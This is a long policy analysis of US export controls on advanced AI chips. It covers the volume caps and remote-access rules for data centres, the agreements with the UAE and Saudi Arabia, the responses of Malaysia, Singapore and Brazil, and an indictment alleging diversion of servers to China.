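A volume cap limits the total computing power of each chip exported to China and Macau to 50% of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States since that chip went on sale there. If American customers have received 400,000 H200s, for example, up to 200,000 can go to China and Macau. Because the cap is cumulative, it stays high after American buyers move on to a newer model. A company with two qualifying products has two allowances. The cap keeps China's supply of each chip below America's but sets no absolute limit.

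Applicants must also certify that the exports will not delay any order from an American customer or divert factory capacity that would have served one. BIS can check order books for delays, but diverted capacity is harder to verify because nobody can observe what a factory would otherwise have produced.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample if it chooses the sample itself. This is a strong check against a seller shipping a better chip than it declared, but it does not show what happens after delivery.

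After delivery, BIS relies on the Chinese recipient. The applicant must submit the recipient's KYC procedures to prevent military, intelligence and listed users from accessing the chips remotely, and describe the site's physical security. It must also list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that the recipient will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

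A Chinese cloud company must screen out Chinese military users for the US government. It reports on this screening through the American seller, which has an interest in continuing to sell to it. BIS may check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but inside China it has to rely on visits arranged by the Chinese commerce ministry. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of additional paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which leaves hardly any time to look into a list of remote users.

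The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial for a chip that its parent in Shenzhen might receive. This may be because only direct exports are certain to pass through an American laboratory, but the rule makes a licence easier to obtain in China, where American inspectors have the least freedom.

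### Payments to the US government

The January rule contains no payment term, but the government has sought money from these sales in other ways. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government expected 15% of H20 revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The following month he imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, and exempted those meant for use in American data centres. H200s bound for China are made in Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing under the January rule, so they incur the tariff.

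The detour probably has a legal purpose as well. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the statute behind the EAR forbids fees for considering a licence application. Taking a direct share of export revenue could be challenged under both rules, while a charge on imports avoids the constitutional ban and perhaps the ban on fees.

Critics argue that taking payment for licences undermines the case for the controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned in August 2025 against giving the government an incentive to grant licences. The administration answered that the H20 was an old chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That argument, if correct, would justify the sale without a payment, and a payment does not make the chip any less useful to a Chinese laboratory.

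In the earlier example, a sale gained the exporting country $1 million, or cost it $4 million if the chips were diverted, so the highest acceptable risk of diversion was 20%. If Nvidia pays $250,000 to the Treasury, the country as a whole is no richer and the limit stays at 20%. If the Chinese buyer pays the $250,000 on top of the price, the limit rises to 25%. A payment from the buyer could justify slightly more risk, but only if officials had estimated the risk first. A flat percentage for every buyer suggests that they set the charge without an estimate. The arrangement also makes it harder to persuade allied governments to give up their own companies' sales to China on security grounds.

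### Chinese companies outside China

The guidance of 31 May 2026 dealt with confusion that BIS had created. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad dates from 17 November 2023. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide licensing provision. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule, companies could reasonably ask whether the older requirement still applied.

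BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the licence requirement had never lapsed. It presented this as a clarification, which implies that anyone who had supplied a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence during the previous year had broken the law. It directed readers to the procedure for disclosing their own violations. It also allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice", which avoided shutting down working data centres but gave operators no assurance of how long the permission would last.

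The guidance covers chips supplied to Chinese companies. It did not stop a Malaysian company from buying the same chips and renting their computing power to a customer in Beijing.

### Remote access

BIS had deliberately left that route open. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. The chip stays in place and the customer receives only results, so nothing has been exported. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act "by an overwhelming majority" in January 2026. The bill would bring remote access under export control law.

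In November 2026 BIS used its existing powers to control the supply of chips to data centres that rent out computing power. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not declare the renting itself to be an export. A licence is required if the supplier knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. BIS reviews applications case by case.

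"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. That is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in most countries receive each year without a licence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H200. The same training would take roughly five months on 750 H200s, which is just under the threshold. The threshold should therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips in one place to train a leading model of 2026, but it should not stop the company from training a model comparable to the best Chinese models of two years earlier.

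An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among its own buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that the total covers "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators. It could easily run finished models for its customers on them, but training one large model across them would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly. If the company connected the sites well enough to do this, they might count as linked, but the operators might not know.

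The control also applies after the original sale. Under the EAR, a change in a chip's end use or end user within a foreign country counts as an in-country transfer, even if the chip stays where it is. A data centre that starts with European customers and later gives a Chinese customer more than 12 million TPP therefore needs a licence at that point, whether or not it was party to the original export. Foreign server makers also cannot rely on the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

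Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. An operator that checks only the name on the contract will miss that a Singapore company has a parent in Shenzhen. Company registers may reveal the parent, but a nominee shareholder can conceal it.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user, because it considers them a smaller threat to national security. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, which runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops large language models. The same chips can do both jobs, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what a tenant is computing as well as who the tenant is. Tenants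 have good commercial reasons not to reveal what they are computing.

### A data centre with a Chinese-owned tenant

Suppose that a Malaysian-owned company in Johor orders 2,000 H200s. Its largest prospective tenant is a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

Since 19 November the whole order has needed a licence because it is going to Malaysia and the operator is not American. This requirement applies whoever the tenants are and whatever the seller knows about them. A tenant may create a second licence requirement, depending on the arrangement.

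| What the Chinese-owned tenant does | Computing power involved | Licence needed because of the tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 700 chips in Johor | 11.1 million TPP | No |
| Rents 700 in Johor and 100 at a linked site | 12.6 million TPP | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| Rents 1,000 in Johor | 15.8 million TPP | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| Rents 1,000, only for a commercial recommender system | 15.8 million TPP | No |
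| Buys 100 and houses them in Johor | 1.6 million TPP | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

The last row follows from the older requirement on Chinese-owned companies, which has no minimum quantity. The tenant would probably be refused a licence for 100 chips of its own, yet it can rent 700 identical ones in the same building without triggering a licence requirement. This has some logic, since an operator can cut off a tenant and a tenant cannot carry rented chips away. But renting chips is almost as useful as owning them for training a model, so Chinese companies have a strong reason to rent.

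If the tenant begins with 700 chips and asks for 100 more a year later, the operator needs a licence before it agrees. The operator is probably the only party outside the tenant's group that knows about the request, and the seller committed no violation if it had no reason to expect the increase. If the operator also has a second, smaller tenant with a Chinese parent, it would be prudent to count both tenants' chips together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering "companies" in the plural. The firm advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest, and suggests that industry ask BIS how to calculate the totals.

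### Existing tenants and the February deadline

Operators that provided this much computing power before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The normal limit for deciding an application is also 90 days, so an operator could be sure of meeting the deadline only by applying almost immediately. BIS also gave qualifying shipments already on their way a 30-day grace period.

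Operators object that they bought equipment and signed contracts in reliance on BIS's own published opinions. A company that rented chips to a Chinese customer in 2024 could point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips themselves. That is a reasonable argument for the policy, but it does not show that the earlier business was unlawful. Wiley concludes that the rule leaves much less room for cloud services but does not entirely overturn BIS's old position on them. Operators may therefore have good defences for business done before November but very few for business done after February.

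BIS also issued the rule without inviting comments first. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, noted that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies and that the department relied on the 2018 export control statute to use it. The argument that advance notice would encourage stockpiling is convincing for chip sales but weaker for the details of aggregation and ownership, where early comments could have exposed ambiguities before operators had to act on them. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, less than a month before the deadline for existing tenants.

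BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Companies that want an interpretation of the rule that will last now have to consider the views of at least those two bodies as well as BIS, which issues the licences.

### Chips made to order

A Chinese company could also avoid Nvidia by designing its own AI chip and having a factory in Taiwan make it under another company's name. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) addressed this by requiring factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless a trusted designer ordered it or they can show otherwise. They can do so, for example, if a reliable packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be controlled.

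The November 2026 rule narrows those ways out for designers based in countries that need a licence for AI chips, or with an ultimate parent there. A factory or packaging company has a better chance of enforcing such a rule than a distributor, because it can measure the chips it handles. A distributor has only the customer's account of what will happen to them later.

### Five more countries

The other main part of the November 2026 rule requires a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS justified this by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

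Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Johor without waiting for approval, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. Local operators have reason to call this protectionism. The security argument for it is that American courts can reach an American parent's assets and executives. But this does not make an American operator's tenants any more trustworthy, and the control on remote access also applies to American-owned data centres.

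Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no evidence for choosing each of the five countries. A busy port or a large electronics industry does not show that a government tolerates smuggling. The article also questions how much new licences would reduce diversion compared with better enforcement of existing rules. BIS may be unable to publish details of open investigations. Licence applications also give officials the buyer's name and the quantity before the chips leave, which they would otherwise learn only afterwards, if at all. However, a government that does not know why it was listed cannot know what it would have to change to be removed.

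BIS plans to monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The possible consequences it lists are import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export control system, and Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reported that two Singapore ministries responded by consulting affected companies and saying they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

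Import restrictions could hurt a country such as Malaysia, which sells a great deal to the United States, far more than losing some data centres would, so the threat of them gives its government a reason to enforce a foreign law. But BIS has not defined what counts as tolerating evasion or how much enforcement would be enough, and its summary of the rule includes no reward for cooperation. A government that expects to remain under suspicion whatever it does has more reason to ask for a written agreement before spending money on customs inspections.

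## What agreements with importing countries say and how they have held

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) began bargaining for AI chips well before the November 2026 rule, and it has obtained more of its terms in writing than most importing countries. BIS has required licences to export advanced AI chips there since November 2023 because officials feared the chips would end up in China. The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that the state effectively controls. G42 used to have close ties with Chinese firms, including Huawei.

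### The May 2025 framework

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, days after his administration announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule and its national caps. During the visit, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The official summary, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. Under it, the United States would "facilitate" cooperation, including a 1-gigawatt data centre that would meet "robust US security standards" and form the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus. Both governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. A joint working group would start monitoring progress within 30 days.

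The summary gives no number of chips, security standard or penalty. A second announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), adds that G42 will build the campus. Its computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". The governments also promised to work together to strengthen know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the agreement contained "strong security guarantees", but the department did not publish them.

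*US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, an October 2025 Bloomberg report in The Star, cites unnamed officials for its figures. It reports that the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. The UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips it received. At one point before the visit, the United States had planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year.

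The way the quota is divided reduces the need for inspectors, because American companies would receive about 400,000 of the 500,000 chips and American courts can fine those companies without Emirati help. The 100,000 chips for G42 are harder to protect because G42 answers mainly to its own government.

### A year from announcement to delivery

BIS issued the first licences after nearly five months, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, none of them for G42. A US official told Bloomberg that the approval followed concrete Emirati plans for matching investment, and other sources said the timing of further licences would depend partly on more such plans. The slow pace frustrated some Emirati officials. Some American officials thought the security conditions lacked detail and that the United States had received too little in return for the larger quota, especially on China.

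Exchanging chips for investment in instalments makes sense for governments that cannot take each other to court. Suppose the UAE plans to invest $20 billion in return for $20 billion of chips. If it invests everything first, it could receive none of the chips. If the two sides trade in ten equal instalments, neither can lose more than $2 billion when the other fails to deliver.

The investments could also serve like a security deposit, since the UAE would own assets that American authorities could freeze. But neither government has published a term that would make the UAE forfeit those assets if chips were diverted. An official could confirm every dollar-for-dollar matching payment without learning anything about who was using the chips.

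Matching may not be very demanding either. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. At an illustrative $50,000 per chip, the full annual quota would cost $25 billion. The UAE has not broken its pledge down into projects, so it would be hard to show which investments it made in exchange for chips and which it would have made anyway.

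G42 had to wait for approval until 19 November 2025. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor them. The department did not publish the requirements. The quantity is also slightly unclear, because the department calls GB300s "chips" while Nvidia uses the name for a module containing two GPUs. An inspector would need to know whether each company's limit is 35,000 GPUs or 70,000.

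On the lower reading, the authorisation was about a third of G42's reported share for one year. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that a gigawatt of capacity needs roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) that 200 megawatts of the campus were planned for 2026.

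The first chips under the agreement reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after the announcement, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The joint working group was supposed to start within 30 days but held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the State Department's commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance". That is a fair summary of the bargain, but the governments have not published any delivery deadlines for the United States or any security requirements for G42.

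### What G42 lets American officials see

G42 has built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) for handling American technology under US security conditions. After the March meeting, the State Department described it as "already operational". In May 2026 Al Otaiba called it a "gold standard" with "active oversight by both governments", according to Editorji's *UAE-US AI partnership sets 'global benchmark' for secure tech cooperation* (2026). The public descriptions do not make clear whether American officials inspect the equipment or only read the reports G42 sends them.

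G42 and its American partners are also developing a "common operating picture" to show American officials how G42's chips are being used. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster and every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes). The system is supposed to confirm in real time that only authorised users have access. In March, the State Department said only that G42 and its partners were "exploring" the idea.

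Cryptography can show that nobody altered a log entry after a machine created it, but not that every machine is in the log or that a customer listed as a Singapore company is not working for a parent in Shenzhen. American officials would still have to count the chips and compare the total with the log, and somebody would have to investigate who owns the customers.

If the system works as described, it would still reveal more than most data-centre operators want to disclose. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that states will be more willing to reveal where chips are than what the chips compute. G42 may be more open than the theory predicts because it has much to gain from American supplies and because commercial clusters contain few military secrets. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the arrangement "a voluntary framework", so G42 could presumably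 withdraw unless its unpublished licence conditions forbid it.

An older contract between G42 and Microsoft sets clearer consequences for a breach. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes the "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" that accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, negotiated with input from the US and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to comply with US export controls and, according to Microsoft, to adopt know-your-customer checks that exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the contract, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts.

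The contract has two weaknesses as a security measure. It appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres, and the new campus had no equivalent contract when Chavez wrote in October 2025. Enforcing it also depends on Microsoft bringing a claim against a company in which it owns a stake and has a board seat.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement for the UAE's most important buyers. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the country into Country Group A:5, which receives some of the most favourable treatment under the EAR. For AI chips, however, the benefit goes only to buyers on an approved list:

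- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Companies in the UAE that are not on the list still need a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. A company can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

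Unless G42 and Core42 become American companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to reapply to stay on the list. BIS did not say what becoming American would involve. If it means moving G42's headquarters and a large part of its assets to the United States, American courts would gain the same power over G42 as they have over Microsoft, and BIS would depend less on inspections in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would have given up some control over its leading AI company to secure chips for it.

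BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's own export controls, its military cooperation with the United States, and the presence of a BIS export control officer in the country. The rule includes no annual quota and no duty to match investment, and BIS did not make approval depend on the RTE. BIS expected about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all kinds of goods, which saves companies some work but means that BIS will no longer review those sales before shipment.

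BIS's rules on end users and end uses still apply to approved buyers. Under the November 2026 rule, G42 should therefore need a licence before it uses newly supplied chips to provide a Chinese-owned customer with more than 12 million TPP.

| Document | Who checks compliance | What is public | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 contract, April 2024 | A committee of the two companies | Descriptions of some terms | Financial penalties, arbitration in London |
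| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | A joint working group | A four-paragraph summary | No published consequence |
| Authorisation for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | BIS | The buyers and the maximum quantity | No published consequence specific to the deal; BIS can act under the EAR |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | BIS | The full text | BIS can remove a buyer from the list or impose ordinary EAR penalties |

A private contract and an American regulation bind the Emirati side most firmly. None of the published terms gives the UAE a remedy if the United States stops supplying chips. BIS issued the July rule without first inviting comments, and it could probably reverse the rule just as quickly.

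The 2009 nuclear agreement between the two countries was much more formal. Its text is public, and Congress could review it before it took effect. The UAE gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing and accepted international inspectors. American officials called that agreement a "gold standard", the phrase Al Otaiba now uses for chips. The UAE can fairly cite it as evidence that it honors strict commitments about technology. But neither the public nor an international inspectorate can check whether it is honoring its commitments on chips.

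### What the United States gets in return

Supporters of the Gulf agreements argue that refusing to sell chips would leave the United States with no influence over the data centres that Gulf countries build. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in October 2025 that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" and that Biden's had pushed countries towards China. Supporters can point to G42, which removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Al Otaiba has said that the UAE is "all in on American tech" and is "not hedging".

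Critics doubt that the United States can verify whether the promises made to it are being kept. The American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* argues that the security requirements are unclear and that BIS, which lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025, lacks the resources to enforce them. It cites reports from 2022 that G42 was transferring American semiconductors to China. It also warns that reported business deals between Gulf leaders and the Trump family could keep officials from fully considering the security risks.

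Both sides want the government to publish its security and reporting requirements. The Middle East Institute, which favours more exports to the Gulf, wants this so that companies know what they have to build. Publishing floor plans or network details could help thieves, but BIS could publish the general standards without them, as it did in the AI Diffusion Rule. There seems to be no good security reason to keep all the conditions secret.

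They disagree more deeply about what the UAE would have done without American chips. Huawei was offering potential Emirati customers only a few thousand older-generation chips, plus remote access to better systems in China. Sacks and his allies saw this as a reason to approve American sales quickly. Other officials concluded that Huawei had little to offer. If they were right, the United States could have asked for much more, because a buyer with a poor alternative will accept stricter terms. The timing lends this view some support, since G42 cut its Chinese ties while American officials were still restricting its supplies and before anyone offered it 100,000 chips a year.

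### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which the crown prince chairs. In May 2025 Humain announced plans to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for a 500-megawatt cluster that it would operate itself. The November authorisation let it buy almost twice as many. Humain is also investing in a separate "AI Zone" that Amazon's cloud division will run.

According to Chavez, Saudi Arabia had no public counterpart in October 2025 to the US–UAE framework or the Microsoft–G42 contract. The US and Saudi governments had concluded an AI partnership by the time of the November authorisation, but the detailed security requirements for Humain and G42 remained unpublished. Chavez expected licences for both countries to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to give American officials access to logs and a right to inspect.

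The two Saudi projects pose different risks. In the AI Zone, Amazon would know who its customers were and could face American penalties for lying about them. In Humain's own data centres, BIS would depend on reports from a company that the Saudi state owns. Humain has promised to cut its links with Chinese firms, as the Emirati company G42 did. But the July 2026 rule did not change Saudi Arabia's status, so the country does not yet have access similar to the UAE's.

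### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia tried to reassure Washington by introducing its own permit requirement. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving American high-performance AI chips through the country would need a Malaysian permit, with immediate effect. The ministry relied on a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires a company that knows or suspects that an unlisted item will be misused to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it.

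The permit rule makes it easier to punish smugglers, because Malaysian customs can seize the goods and Malaysian courts can imprison traders whom American courts cannot reach. Malaysia also keeps control of the investigation, which is politically easier than admitting foreign inspectors.

The rule applies only to chips that leave Malaysia, so it does not affect a company that keeps its chips in Johor and rents them to a customer in China. The government also cannot use the rule to find out who has chips. If a smuggler declares a shipment of AI servers as ordinary computers, customs officers have to notice the false description without a record of the original buyer to check it against.

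### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The United States has also tried to attract partners through broader programmes, such as the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but the companies must still obey US export controls. The programme may make an American system cheaper for a foreign buyer, but it does not entitle the buyer to a licence or protect the buyer if the rules change. Chavez argues that the government should put its separate deals under a consistent framework with formal oversight.

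The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips, minerals and AI among friendly countries. Its members sign a political declaration that does not set up an inspection system or guarantee a supply of chips. The UAE joined on 14 January 2026. In June a second summit ended with a joint statement on AI that 35 countries endorsed, according to UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Partnership Deepens Through Pax Silica Initiative*.

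Singapore is also a member of Pax Silica, but in November 2026 BIS named it as one of five countries with a higher risk of diversion. The United States has worried about diversion through the UAE for longer, yet the UAE kept its list of approved buyers. Singapore evidently could not rely on its membership for access to chips. A more specific arrangement like the UAE's would have given it at least a list of approved companies whose access it could defend.

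### Singapore offers to help with inspections

Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that two Singapore ministries were discussing the rule with American officials within a day of the announcement. Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026) reports that on 17 November the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American authorities check companies in Singapore. Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them.

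This offer lets Singapore admit American inspectors without accepting that American law applies there. It has admitted them before, in June 2025, when it helped BIS visit Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to check its goods, documents and compliance with end-use rules. The United States still put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

Inspections in Singapore would also miss most of the chips that companies buy through the country. According to Tham, statistics from 2025 showed that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Wong said that the vast majority never enter Singapore because sellers ship them directly to other countries. Singapore can help inspectors count the chips in its data centres, but it has much less power over chips that a local company orders for delivery elsewhere.

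On the day Wong spoke, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Singapore could reasonably ask for an approved list like the UAE's, since it has already accepted an inspection.

### Brazil and Thailand

Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that Brazil's government said it was assessing the rule's effects. The rule is not an embargo, but Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warned that it could affect the federal government's plan to buy a supercomputer, as well as the private data centres that Brazil is encouraging through the Redata programme. A Brazilian ministry may therefore need American permission for chips that the July rule lets the UAE's armed forces receive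 without a licence.

The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complained that BIS never explained why it had included Brazil. It suggested the most likely reason was a large data centre that developers are building for TikTok at the port of Pecém. If that is right, the country-wide licence fills a gap in BIS's remote-access control, which exempts commercial recommender systems such as TikTok's. The licence would let BIS examine the chips before they reached Pecém, even if TikTok planned to use them only for recommendations.

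*US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) warned that data-centre costs could rise and that American cloud companies could gain an advantage from their exemption.

### Malaysia accepts some conditions and rejects others

Malaysia has more to lose than most of the countries on the list. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply with the American rule. The government also asked Washington to clarify the rule, and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it received the official requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day a deputy minister announced a review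 of chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, set limits on this cooperation in parliament on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept a condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" but to accept the American terms if it wanted to develop its semiconductor industry. He would not accept any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets.

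Anwar was talking about chips that companies make in Malaysia, while BIS's November rule sets a new licence requirement for advanced AI chips that companies bring into the country. An operator in Johor cannot tell from his statement whether the government will help BIS investigate a Chinese-owned tenant. The statement shows that Malaysia wants to keep both American and Chinese investors, and it will probably resist an agreement that requires it to exclude either.

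On the same day, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the American rule without knowing who was importing the chips, and that it had asked the United States for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

American officials usually complain that they cannot see what happens to chips after delivery, but Johari complains that his own officials do not know where the chips were delivered. Nvidia and its distributors have the delivery locations in their sales records, and BIS will now get much of this information from licence applications and exporters' reports.

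US law generally keeps licensing information confidential, but the commerce secretary can release it if that is in the national interest. Giving Malaysian customs the company names and chip quantities would carry some risk, because a corrupt official could warn a smuggler. Without that information, Malaysia would have to investigate re-exports with little idea of which companies to visit or how many chips to expect there.

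## What criminal cases show about how chips are diverted

Criminal investigators can get the kind of records that Malaysia's trade minister says his officials lack. A US grand jury can order a company to hand over purchase orders and emails, and agents can trace payments and read private messages. The cases describe the path of particular chips in more detail than trade statistics do, but much of that detail remains unproven.

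A US case usually starts with a complaint, which an investigator swears to, or an indictment, which a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution. Nobody has yet challenged the evidence in court. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the crime, though not necessarily every detail that prosecutors have published, and the plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. A charge that the defendant denies remains an allegation until a verdict. In the largest chip case, *United States v. Liaw*, one man has pleaded guilty and the first trial is due in March 2027.

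### The charges against people tied to Super Micro

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Each was charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, charges that together carry a maximum sentence of 30 years.

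According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro shipped the servers through Taiwan to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

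Prosecutors did not name Company-1's country. In 2024 and 2025 a seller needed no licence to export such servers to a buyer in Malaysia or Thailand with no Chinese parent, so a seller that believed the documents would have had no reason to apply for one. Under the November 2026 rule, an order from either country would now go to BIS, but the buyer could still give BIS the same false documents.

Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In the March announcement, prosecutors gave a specific figure for diversion only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when they said at least $510 million worth went to China, although news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. If a server with eight GPUs cost an illustrative $400,000, $510 million would buy about 1,275 servers containing 10,200 chips. That is more than thirteen times the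 number of H200s at which BIS's remote-access control begins.

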